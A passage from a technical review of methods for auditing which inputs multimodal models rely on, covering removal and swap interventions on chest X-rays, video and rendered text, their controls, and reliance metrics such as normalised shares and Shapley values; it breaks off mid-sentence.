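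With a standard prompt, the tested models rarely declined unanswerable exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B 4.0% and GPT-5 4.9%. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these rates to 41.7%, 18.2% and 37.2%, respectively, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by between 1 and 6.5 points. Much of the failure to decline therefore depends on the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also missed some kinds of gap more often than others. With the stricter prompt and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but only 26.2% of those whose images were partly masked or cropped.

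Giving a model the option to decline does not solve the problem by itself. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), the correct choice was "none of the above" whenever the modality in question was missing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, chose it in 3.04% of cases when the video frames were blacked out and 1.06% when the audio was removed. After further training, a smaller model learned to decline when the frames were black, but it still scored 0% when the audio was missing.

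A task contract could handle these cases by listing the combinations of inputs that are enough to justify an answer. If none of these combinations were available, the model should decline, and the auditor would not apply the renormalised weights. The auditor could then restore the missing source to test whether the model declined because of the gap or would have declined anyway. Javadov and colleagues already restore inputs in this way to check a model's statement that it had enough evidence.

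### Where the reference comes from

Domain rules like those in the grid contract are explicit, and an auditor can apply them to thousands of scenarios. They work best where the field agrees on how to reach an answer. For example, engineers largely agree on which record defines the state of a line.

People often mark the evidence in pictures directly. Radiologists can outline the part of an X-ray that shows a finding, and a driving benchmark called GoldenView identifies the camera that shows what a question is about. *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) explains that a model sees six simultaneous camera images and gets credit only if it picks both the right answer and the right camera.

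Several cameras may show the same thing, but the instructions in *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) call for marking exactly one camera, and the clearest view if several are useful. Questions that no view supports are marked "none of the above." If a cyclist is visible from both the front and the front-left cameras, a model that detected the cyclist in the less clear view would be scored as wrong, because the marked camera is the best evidence, which is only sometimes the required evidence.

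Another approach is to test what people can answer from each input alone. Zhang and colleagues first showed three people the image, question and options, and kept questions that most of them answered correctly. Five people then answered from the image and options, and five from the question and options. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of the five were right. The researchers labelled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks this way.

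| Label | Image and options enough? | Question and options enough? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | The capital of Wyoming, with Wyoming highlighted on a map |
| Visual-dominant | Yes | No | The type of shoes a man is wearing |
| Textual-dominant | No | Yes | The colour of the sidewalk |
| Synergistic | No | No | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch |

These labels measure which inputs are sufficient to answer a question, so they cannot be used directly as a standard for which evidence a model should use. The sidewalk question is labelled "textual-dominant" although it is about the picture. Another question asks which object has a green blanket on its back and offers a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. People without the picture chose the horse because it is the only option that would plausibly carry a blanket, and people without the question chose it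 because horses fill the picture. The question is labelled "redundant", although neither group had to connect the blanket with the horse.

Guessing also affects the labels. If five people guess independently among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, as in some of the science questions, that happens half the time. Agreement between annotators was 0.76 when they saw everything, 0.56 with the image alone and 0.63 with the text alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on one input can depend on what the annotators already know.

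Researchers can also ask people to rate redundancy, uniqueness and synergy directly. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried this with three annotators and 50 examples from each of five datasets. Agreement on the four ratings ranged from 0.43 to 0.54 overall. On two datasets of questions about images, agreement on synergy was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One annotator considered the image unique evidence because it shows the answer, while the other two considered the evidence synergistic because the image is useless without the question.

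The grid contract avoids this dispute by separating the query from the evidence. The question specifies what to find, and only the inputs count as evidence. On this view, the chair question requires one source, the picture. Synergy would require a question that depends on two sources of evidence together, such as how much power flows between two regions when a table gives the flow on each numbered line and only the map shows which lines connect the regions.

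Designers can avoid much of the argument over which evidence a task requires by building tasks in which only one input holds the answer. *MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, allows exactly one audio or visual clue per question, so the reference weight is 1 for that input and 0 for the others. These tasks are less realistic, since a grid operator or a doctor usually has to combine several sources. They also need a text-only control, because the wording may still reveal the answer.

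Observing which evidence a model uses cannot establish which evidence a task requires. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, decomposed the predictions of 26 models on four benchmarks. On a set of questions about medical images, the models relied less on the combination of image and text, and more on language alone, than they did on a general benchmark. Xiu and colleagues present these results as descriptions of model behavior. An auditor who treated them as requirements would conclude that images matter less for medical questions, and would approve the reliance on language that the audit should detect.

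### The same evidence in another form

Setting reference weights for "text" and "image" can lead auditors to confuse the content of evidence (what it establishes) with its carrier (the form in which it reaches the model). An engineer needs the measurements in a printed table just as much after the table is scanned, but the model then receives them as an image.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, varied the format of the evidence while keeping its content the same. They first asked each of 13 models a question five times without evidence, and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts.

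They compare the two rates with a normalised gap:

*G* = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

A positive gap means that the model followed the passage more often when it was shown as an image than as text. Nine of the 13 models had positive gaps on each of two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest, 42.9 and 22.6, while GPT-5.4 had gaps of 15.3 and 3.8. On the first dataset, however, eight models were within 5 points of zero, and two older LLaVA models followed text more often on both. The normalisation can also make a small difference look large. Rates of 5% and 2% give a gap of 42.9, the same as rates of 50% and 20%.

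Lee and colleagues next gave the models a text passage and an image passage that supported two different wrong answers. Reversing the order of the passages reversed whether the text or the image was favored for eight models on one dataset and six on the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, went from a gap of −69 with the text last to +74 with the image last, so it mostly followed the second passage on that dataset. An auditor who tested such a model in only one order could mistake this effect for a stable preference for text or images.

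Part of the effect comes from how a model's software prepares images. Making Qwen2.5-VL divide images the way LLaVA does moved its gap on single passages from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The reverse change hardly affected LLaVA. Changing the colour of the whole passage or its background made little difference, but highlighting the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

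The earlier *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that most models were more accurate with text. It tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as an image and as a mixture, and counted only questions whose wording the model had transcribed correctly. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered 84.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly as text and 77.0% as images. Depending on the model, between 6.6% and 90.7% of questions received the same answer in all three forms. These results are compatible with those of the other study, which measures how often a passage overrides the answer a model gives without it, rather than accuracy on a question.

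The reference should therefore depend on what the evidence contains, wherever it appears. Zhao and colleagues make this possible with counterfactual siblings, which are versions of a scenario with the same physical state and correct answer but with selected evidence moved or contradicted. If the measurements move from a table to the report, the weight assigned to them should move to the report too. An event name remains forbidden even when it appears in a screenshot. The experiments with rendered text support this rule only for documents, because a photograph or chart rarely has an exact equivalent in words.

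### Who sets the norm

Experts may disagree about the weights, and the result can depend on whose weights are used. Suppose one engineer gives the map a weight of 0.8 and the measurements 0.2, a second engineer reverses these weights, and both give the report a weight of 0. A model that relies only on the map has a grounding score of 0.97 under the first engineer's weights and 0.24 under the second's.

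Zhao and colleagues respond to such disagreement by recording it as a reference interval, rather than choosing one figure after seeing the results. In this example, the weight on the map would run from 0.2 to 0.8. The interval shows that the verdict depends on whom the auditor asks, but it does not provide a verdict. Their grounding formula takes a single set of weights, and they give no rule for applying it to an interval. Wide disagreement makes the audit lenient if a model has to pass at only one point in the interval, and can make passing impossible if it has to pass at every point.

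Fractional weights are used for tasks that need several inputs together, and one input gets all the weight only when it is enough by itself. This works for joint requirements but not for alternative routes. Suppose the map alone or the measurements alone would justify the answer, and the auditor gives each a weight of 0.5. A model that relies on only one of them scores 0.71, while a model that relies equally on both scores 1. Listing the routes separately and scoring the model against the closest one would remove this penalty, but only for routes someone thought to list.

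A model may find relevant evidence that nobody listed. For example, an incident report might name the event and also contain a repair crew's remark that a tree is lying across a line. If the contract gives the report a weight of 0 because whoever wrote the contract was thinking of the event name, a model that infers the fault from the fallen tree gets a grounding score of 0, even though it reasoned from a real observation.

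The auditor can separate the two explanations with a counterfactual sibling that changes the event name but keeps the crew's remark about the tree, then check whether the model still gives the right answer. The result shows which part of the report the model used, but not whether it should have used that part. An operator who wants the fastest diagnosis would allow the crew's remark as evidence, while one who wants an independent check on the crew would exclude it. The auditor cannot settle that choice by testing the model.

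If the operator decides to admit the remark, the auditor can write a new contract but has to test it on new scenarios, to avoid fitting the requirement to the model's behaviour. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues have reviewers check the references independently of the models' outputs. The drawback is that if reviewers fail to foresee a route, they can learn about it from a model only after the audit has marked it as a failure.

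## Removing, blanking and swapping an input

Once a contract specifies the evidence that a task requires, the auditor can start changing the inputs. The meaning of a changed answer depends on the alteration, because the same model can answer quite differently when the image is deleted, replaced with noise or swapped for another patient's. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tried these and other alterations on eight systems that answer questions about chest X-rays.

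### What each alteration tests

Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the model has correctly answered yes.

| Alteration | What it tests | What can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the image | Whether the question alone leads to the same answer | The model may refuse or fall back on a default answer |
| Show a blank or noise image | Whether the answer needs any visual content | The model may treat noise as an image with nothing wrong in it |
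| Show an unrelated photograph | Whether the model notices that the image does not fit the question | Noticing a cat requires no medical knowledge |
| Show another patient's X-ray with pneumonia | Whether the answer survives a change of patient and equipment | A careful reader and a model that ignores images both keep their answer |
| Show another patient's X-ray without pneumonia | Whether the answer follows the evidence | The two X-rays differ in other ways too |
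| Hide the region that shows the pneumonia | Whether the answer depends on that region | Evidence may remain outside it, and a black rectangle is unusual |
| Hide an equal region elsewhere | How much any black rectangle disturbs the model | That region may also contain evidence |

In the X-ray audit, removing the image, replacing it with noise and replacing it with an unrelated photograph had different effects. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers and answered yes to 30.5% of the questions. With noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer it gave was no. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of the 1,852 questions about findings when the image was missing, but answered more than half of them when it received noise. With the cat photograph, it usually replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

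Accuracy after removal is also hard to interpret. The correct answer is no for 750 of those 1,852 questions, so a model that always answers no when given noise scores 40.5%. If the correct answer were no for three quarters of the questions, the same model would score 75%. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that such a score depends on the model's default answer and the mix of labels, and is little evidence of how the model treats a real X-ray.

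A wrong picture can mislead a model as well as deprive it of evidence. *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026) collected 2,500 English captions containing expressions whose Chinese translation depends on the picture. Qwen3.5-27B resolved every marked ambiguity in 46.5% of the test captions with the right picture, 38.1% with none and 36.1% with a random one. For Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 44.5%, 36.2% and 34.4%. Removing the picture lowered both models' scores by about 8 points, a clearer effect than that of swapping in a random one. Each model resolved only about 20 fewer captions with a random picture than with none, which is weak evidence that the wrong picture misled it.

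When removing an input has little effect, the model may have ignored it or found the same evidence elsewhere. One way to investigate is to leave only that input intact. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corrupting the audio lowered accuracy by at most 1% on a normalised scale, compared with 7% for video and 22% for text. With only one input intact, accuracy averaged 36.4% for audio, 68.7% for video and 79.6% for text. The audio therefore could not adequately replace the other inputs, although the corrupted text and video may also have misled the models.

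### Controls

An intervention should change only one thing, but it is easy to change the prompt's wording by accident. Telling GPT-5.1 that an image was missing lowered its accuracy, and Javadov and colleagues found that asking a model to assess its evidence along with its answer lowered accuracy on identical inputs. An auditor who used that longer prompt only when an input was missing would attribute part of the prompt's effect to the missing input. Javadov and colleagues therefore used plain prompts throughout to measure behaviour. When they repeated the measurements with the self-report prompt, the gaps between stated and actual dependence widened, so their main figures are the more conservative ones.

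Software can also fail to read a model's answers because of how the question is worded. When Lotfinia and colleagues used a shorter question without the instruction to reply in one word, the software found an answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, in only 1.5% of 452 cases. Even those were errors, because the software had picked out the "No" in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Zhao and colleagues guard against such problems by recording whether each output and each intervention was valid and reporting validity next to the alignment scores. Otherwise, a model could look faithful because it failed to answer the difficult cases.

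Running a model repeatedly on the same input shows how often its answers change by chance. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, two runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The other 32% of answers would change even if the auditor left the input alone, so only a change rate well above 32% would count as an effect. The X-ray audit kept this noise low by always taking each model's most probable next word. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which never received an image, still changed 0.7% of its answers when the researchers sent the same prompt again.

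A sham edit changes the format of an input but leaves the evidence intact. For example, the auditor might resave an X-ray at a different image quality or reorder the columns of a table. If answers change as often after a sham edit as after the real intervention, the editing itself is causing the changes. Recolouring a rendered passage is also a sham edit, and it had little effect in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

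Positive controls address the opposite error, a test too weak to detect reliance. The auditor runs the test on a system that is known to use the input and checks that the result is positive. Lotfinia and colleagues included an image classifier built on RAD-DINO, a frozen image encoder, with one simple statistical model for each finding. The classifier ignores the prompt's wording, so any differences between its answers to the same question must come from the X-rays.

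A text-only control works best when nothing else about the model changes. Pan and colleagues compared two smaller vision-language models with a separate language model, so the measured gain of 8.5 percentage points reflects both the picture and the difference in training. For the two larger models, they ran the same model without the picture.

The reverse control removes the question and keeps the image. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) used it in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, on a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture. Six configurations of strong models still chose the right option 39.5% to 56.0% of the time when they saw only the image and the options, 5 to 17 points less than when they also saw the question. Guessing would have scored 0.38%, because a model had to choose correctly under every rotation of the options. With the question but no image, the same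 configurations scored 4.4% to 29.1%. A text-only control would therefore show that the multiple-choice items need the image, but miss that many of them can be answered without the question.

### Swapping X-rays between patients

The X-ray audit used 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452, the finding was present and radiologists had marked its location. Another 1,400 asked about findings in X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection, with 650 yes answers and 750 no answers. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the image, and 576 of those sentences contained an inserted error.

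The eight systems were three general-purpose multimodal models, two medical multimodal models, two text-only controls that received only the question, and the RAD-DINO classifier.

For each of the 1,852 questions about findings, the researchers drew two replacement X-rays from other patients. One had the same label as the original for the finding in question, and the other had the opposite label. They then took the answers that were correct for the original X-ray and counted how many changed:

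- *F*ₛ is the percentage that changed under the same-label swap.
- *F*ₒ is the percentage that changed under the opposite-label swap.
- *F*ₒ − *F*ₛ is the "swap specificity premium".

A model that read every image correctly would change all of its answers under the opposite-label swap and none under the other swap, for a premium of 100. A model would score 0 if it always answered yes (0 − 0), changed its answer whenever the image changed (100 − 100), or chose yes or no at random with equal probability (50 − 50).

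| System | Input | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Premium (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
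| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |

Accuracy covers all 2,548 questions, except for the classifier, which could not take the questions about sentences. Gemma's premium differs slightly from the subtraction because the premium counts only cases that Gemma answered in all three versions.

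The results for Mistral-Small-4 show why one swap is not enough. Of its 800 correct answers, about 120 changed when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, and about 109 changed when it was swapped for one with the same label. The premium is 15.0 − 13.6 = 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 3.9, so the changes did not follow the label. An auditor who ran only the opposite-label swap would see 15% of the answers change and might conclude that the model was reading the X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues used a version compressed to 4 bits per number and did not compare it with the original, so the result may not hold for the full model.

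They sorted the systems into three categories using a rule they set before running the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if its premium is positive and the 95% interval excludes zero, as was the case for the first four systems in the table. It "ignores the image" if no correct answer changes under either swap. Mistral-Small-4 is "unstable" because it meets neither criterion.

These categories are less informative than the rates. With enough questions, a system with a premium of 2 points would count as using the image, while a single changed answer is enough to keep a system from counting as ignoring it. LLaVA-Med-7B occasionally returned nothing but otherwise always answered yes. Counting the empty responses as changes would give rates of 1.5% and 1.3% and make the model "unstable".

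The four systems that used the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. These answers are wrong for the new X-ray, but the swap does not show whether the model ignored the image or misread it. How often the systems changed their answers depended heavily on the condition. All four changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their answers about pneumonia and consolidation, two conditions that cloud the lung. Three of them changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of their answers about atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung.

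The same rule put each system in the same category as before on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. The four systems that used the image had premiums of 26.3 to 51.5 points, and Mistral-Small-4 had a premium of 0.8 points. The agreement means little for the text-only controls, which could not react to any image. The classifier also had an advantage, because the researchers had trained its CheXpert version on images from that collection.

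### Hiding the region that radiologists marked

A swap shows whether an answer depends on the image, but not which part it depends on. For the 452 questions with marked regions, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region with a black rectangle and counted the correct answers that changed. They then put a rectangle of the same size in a far corner of the original image. In another version, they put it at a matched position, usually the same spot on the opposite side of the chest.

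| System | Changed, marked region hidden (%) | Changed, corner hidden (%) | Changed, matched position hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

In all four systems, hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding either of the other regions. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference between hiding the marked region and hiding the matched position was only 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.0. The answers of LLaVA-Med-7B and the text-only controls did not change. Mistral-Small-4 had answered yes in only 25 of these cases, too few to interpret.

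Hiding the marked region can understate how much a system uses the image. It changed only 6.3% of the classifier's correct answers, even though the classifier reacts only to the image and had the highest premium under the swaps. An auditor who used only this test would rank the classifier last of the four systems in image use. The classifier may rely on signs spread across the X-ray, or on evidence just outside the marked region.

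Two radiologists who viewed the same altered images provide another positive control. Both were told to judge from whatever remained visible. When the marked region was removed, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal models that used the image fell between them on those cases, at 20.5% to 27.7%. The marks were also imprecise. Two radiologists checked a sample of 120 marked regions, and one judged 58 accurate and the other 47. On the cases whose marks one of the radiologists had judged accurate, the two radiologists' rates of change rose to 62.2% and 24.4%. A model that changes 30% of its correct answers is therefore not necessarily ignoring the evidence in the other 70%.

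The models' confidence did not show which answers depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B gave an average probability of 82.3% to the correct answers that changed when the region disappeared, and 93.5% to those that did not. The other models that used the image showed the same pattern, so selecting the most confident answers would favour those that stayed the same without the marked region.

### How the text-only model and the radiologists scored

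MedGemma-27B-text, the stronger text-only control, scored 55.3% on the full set without seeing an X-ray, higher than both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4. It refused to answer 251 of the questions about sentences. Counting all its non-answers as errors would lower its score to 49.8%, still above the other two.

The model said yes to 92.6% of all questions about findings. It therefore did best on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, scoring 91.8%, although always saying yes would have scored 100%. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%.

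Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on yes cases and on no cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Lotfinia and colleagues used it for the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 61.0%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4% and the text-only control 53.0%. The three multimodal models' gains from seeing the image were modest, at 4.6 to 10.4 points over the control on the questions that both the model and the control had answered.

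Two of the study's three radiologists read 200 cases, half of which had the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

All three radiologists also read 80 harder cases, chosen partly because models had failed on them. They scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it always says yes and the finding was present in every case, so a benchmark made only of patients who have the finding would have ranked it above all three radiologists.

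### Silent clips and black frames

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* applies removal and swapping to video in its benchmark, MMA-Bench. The benchmark has 658 short clips in which the object making the sound is clearly visible, such as a ringing church bell. Each clip comes with one question about the picture and another about the soundtrack. The researchers muted the sound, blacked out the frames, or replaced the soundtrack with one from another category, so footage of the bell might be paired with the sound of barking.

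Silencing the clips raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about sound from 60.4% to 95.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 57.2% to 91.8%. Both models had to choose a category and could work out the likely sound from the picture. The study takes the rise as a sign that vision dominates. Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded to the soundtrack, which often led it to the wrong category, since its accuracy could not have risen 35 points unless at least 35% of its answers changed.

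With swapped soundtracks, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the actual sound in 25.0% of clips and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 9.4%. Both models had looked almost perfect on silent clips, even though they could not perform the task with nothing to hear. The swap exposed this problem because the picture and the soundtrack then implied different answers.

The forced choice gave the models no way to decline. When the test added "none of the above" as an option, failure rates varied widely between models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always failed.

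| Model | Chose "none of the above", black frames (%) | Chose "none of the above", silent track (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBridge | 55.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 47.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| PandaGPT | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Every model declined less often when the sound was missing than when the picture was missing. This fits the earlier result, since a picture can suggest the missing sound, as a visible dog suggests a bark. The study's tables list the Gemini Pro model as version 1.5 in one place and 2.5 in another. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current ones.

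A high rate of "none of the above" answers does not prove that a model detected the gap, since a weak model might choose that option because it recognised little. ChatBridge, which has the highest rates in the table, identified only 51.6% of the pictures and 41.6% of the sounds when both streams were present and matched.

### When the altered input is unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may change its answer because the altered input is unfamiliar, not because it lost evidence it had been using. Models train on ordinary X-rays, seldom on ones with black rectangles, so their responses to the altered images may have little to do with how they read normal ones.

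Such responses can be arbitrary. The RAD-DINO classifier has no category for "not an X-ray", so it converts any picture into a probability of disease. It answered yes to 76.6% of the questions about findings when the image was noise and to 84.0% when it was the cat. The multimodal models that use the image answered no to the same pictures or refused to answer. These responses don't show how either kind of system uses a real X-ray.

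A strange input can also hide a model's reliance on the image. The multimodal models that used the image always answered no when shown noise, so every correct no they had given before stayed the same. These made up 25% to 41% of their correct answers. They stayed correct only because the models' default happened to match the right answer, but an auditor who counted unchanged answers might conclude that they had never needed the image.

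When a region is hidden, covering a rectangle of the same size elsewhere estimates how much the covering itself disturbs the model. Subtracting the answers that change under this control leaves 27.0 points for Gemma-4-26B with a rectangle in the corner and 19.8 with a matched rectangle at the mirrored position. The corner rectangle probably disturbs the model too little, because it often covers less of the chest. The matched rectangle can disturb it too much, because some diseases affect both lungs and the mirrored position may contain real evidence. In cases of fluid in the lungs, the matched rectangle left only 42% to 67% of the multimodal image users' correct answers unchanged, compared with 73% to 88% for the corner rectangle.

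Gemma's dependence on the marked region is large enough to remain after either correction. Qwen3-VL-32B's 4.0 points are much less certain. The subtraction also assumes that a black rectangle disrupts the model equally wherever it appears, which nobody has shown.

Swapping one real X-ray for another largely avoids the problem Lotfinia and colleagues warn about, which is that every intervention moves the input away from the training data. In their opposite-label swap, the replacement is an unedited X-ray, and the question is one that a doctor might ask about it. Each swapped pair is in effect a new test question. If the model's original answer was correct, it should change that answer under the opposite-label swap and keep it under the same-label swap. The premium therefore equals the model's accuracy on replacements with the finding plus its accuracy on those without it, minus 100. Strange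 images cannot explain why Mistral-Small-4 had a premium of 1.4 or why LLaVA-Med-7B had a premium of 0.

Swapping in another patient's image is realistic but imprecise, because two patients differ in much more than one finding, and some of the other differences are correlated with that finding. Suppose that patients with a collapsed lung usually have a drainage tube in the chest. A model that relied on the tube would have a high premium without using the appearance of the lung. The same-label swap cannot correct for this, because the replacement patient would usually have a tube as well.

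The researchers could check one such difference, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Portable machines produce a different view, and hospitals use them more for very ill patients. On the 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view, premiums for the image users ran from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 across all questions. The categories did not change. The subset also contains a different mix of questions, so the lower premiums do not prove that the models were using the view as a clue.

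Swaps are less natural when the inputs have to agree with each other. If an auditor of the grid model took the measurements from another event, the map might show a line in service while the measurements showed no current in it. Both records would be genuine, but together they could be physically impossible. Pairing a church bell with the sound of barking creates the same problem. For simulated events, the auditor can avoid this by changing the physical state and recalculating every input from the new state. With recorded data, the auditor has to look for a compatible case or mark the intervention as invalid.

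Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing an X-ray so that only the finding disappears. This would combine the precision of hiding a region with the realism of a swap, provided the editing software left no traces. An auditor could test for traces with a sham edit, using the same software on a healthy part of the X-ray, leaving the finding in place, and checking that the answer stayed the same.

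## Turning changed answers into a measure of reliance

Each alteration gives the auditor two answers, one from the original inputs and one from the altered inputs. The requirement in the task contract is a set of weights that sum to one, so the auditor has to convert these pairs of answers into weights to compare them with the requirement. Zhao and colleagues do this with five quantities, defined here for a single task.

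### From changed answers to shares of reliance

The auditor runs the model once on the complete scenario, then once more for each modality with only that modality neutralised. For each modality *i*, the change in the answer is

δᵢ = *d*(answer with all inputs, answer without input *i*)

The function *d* runs from 0 (no change) to 1, and its form depends on the kind of answer:

- If the model gives a probability for each possible answer, *d* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
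- If the model gives only its chosen answer, *d* is 1 when the choice changes and 0 when it does not.
- If the answer is a number, *d* is the size of the change divided by a tolerance, with a maximum of 1. With a tolerance of 50, a change from 120 to 105 gives 0.3.

The first two rules can give different results. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a line fault, a generator trip and a change in load, and removing the measurements changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.2, but the model still chooses the line fault, so there is no change under the second rule.

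Dividing each change by the total gives the normalised reliance:

*b*ᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + … + δ_K)

Here *K* is the number of modalities. If removing the map, the measurements and the report produces changes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 respectively, then *b* is (0.67, 0.33, 0). For a requirement of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the grounding score is 0.95.

An unusable output can distort the shares. If the model's answer without the measurements is unreadable, the formula counts that change as zero, and *b* becomes (1, 0, 0), as though the model had ignored the measurements. Zhao and colleagues therefore pass a response only if every intervention on that scenario was valid.

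When a model samples its answers at random, Zhao and colleagues repeat each comparison and average the changes before calculating each input's share. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but an ignored input can still receive a share because some answers change by chance. Suppose 32% of answers change even when the inputs stay the same. If removing the map changes 64% of answers, and removing the report, which the model ignores, changes only the usual 32%, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33 when they should be 1 and 0. Comparing answer probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids this problem.

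### Weak responses and harmful inputs

Normalising discards the size of the response. Changes of (0.02, 0.01, 0) give the same *b* as changes of (0.8, 0.4, 0), although in the first case the model hardly reacted to anything. The audit therefore also records the total response:

*r* = δ₁ + … + δ_K

*r* is 0.03 for the weak response and 1.2 for the strong one. If *r* does not exceed a threshold τᵣ, fixed before testing, Zhao and colleagues mark the case as inconclusive and assign no shares. Assigning equal shares would make a model that ignored all three inputs appear to have used them all. Against the requirement of (0.5, 0.5, 0), its grounding score would be 0.82.

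An average that leaves out the inconclusive cases may describe only a few scenarios. Responsiveness, written ρ, is the share of valid cases in which *r* exceeds the threshold. If a model responds in 5 of 100 valid cases, ρ is 0.05, and its average grounding score describes only those five. In the grid study, the Qwen and Ministral models responded in every case.

Nothing so far refers to the correct answer, so δ cannot distinguish a helpful input from a harmful one. If removing the measurements turns a right answer into a wrong one, δ is 1. If the report names the wrong event and removing it corrects the answer, δ is also 1. The signed effect separates them:

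Δ̄ᵢ = average of [task score with all inputs − task score without input *i*]

The signed effect is positive if the input raised the score on average and negative if it lowered the score. When the sources in the grid study agreed, the average signed effect was +0.552 for the map and +0.458 for the measurements, on a score from 0 to 1. Report text that offered a shortcut had an effect of +0.062, although it had no weight in the contract. A positive effect therefore shows that an input was useful, but whether the model should have used it depends on the contract.

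An average near zero can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. If a report corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, its signed effect is zero even though it changed twenty answers. In the grid study, the effect of a report that contradicted the other evidence was close to zero overall but ranged from −0.080 to +0.100 across the six combinations of model and network. An auditor should therefore give the average δ next to the signed effect.

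### When inputs duplicate or complete each other

All these quantities come from removing one input at a time, which gives misleading results when the inputs overlap. For example, on a yes-or-no task with two inputs, A and B, a model might score 0.5 by guessing when it has neither and 1 when it has both.

If either A or B is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing because the model can still use the other. Both signed effects are zero, and so is *r*. The audit marks the case as inconclusive, as it would for a model that used neither input. If the model needs both inputs, removing either one reduces it to guessing and lowers its score by 0.5.

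Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoid the zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, define an input's value as its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With two inputs there are two orders. If *v* is the accuracy with a given set of inputs, then

φ_A = ½[*v*(A) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

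When either input is enough, A adds 0.5 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, for an average of 0.25. When the model needs both, A adds nothing if it arrives first and 0.5 if it arrives second, which also averages 0.25. The calculation for B is the same.

The tie follows from two properties of Shapley values that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list. The values must sum to the total gain, here 0.5, and two inputs with the same effect in every combination must receive equal values. Any method with these properties would give 0.25 to each input in both cases.

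The interaction separates them. It is the gain from having both inputs minus the gains from having each one alone:

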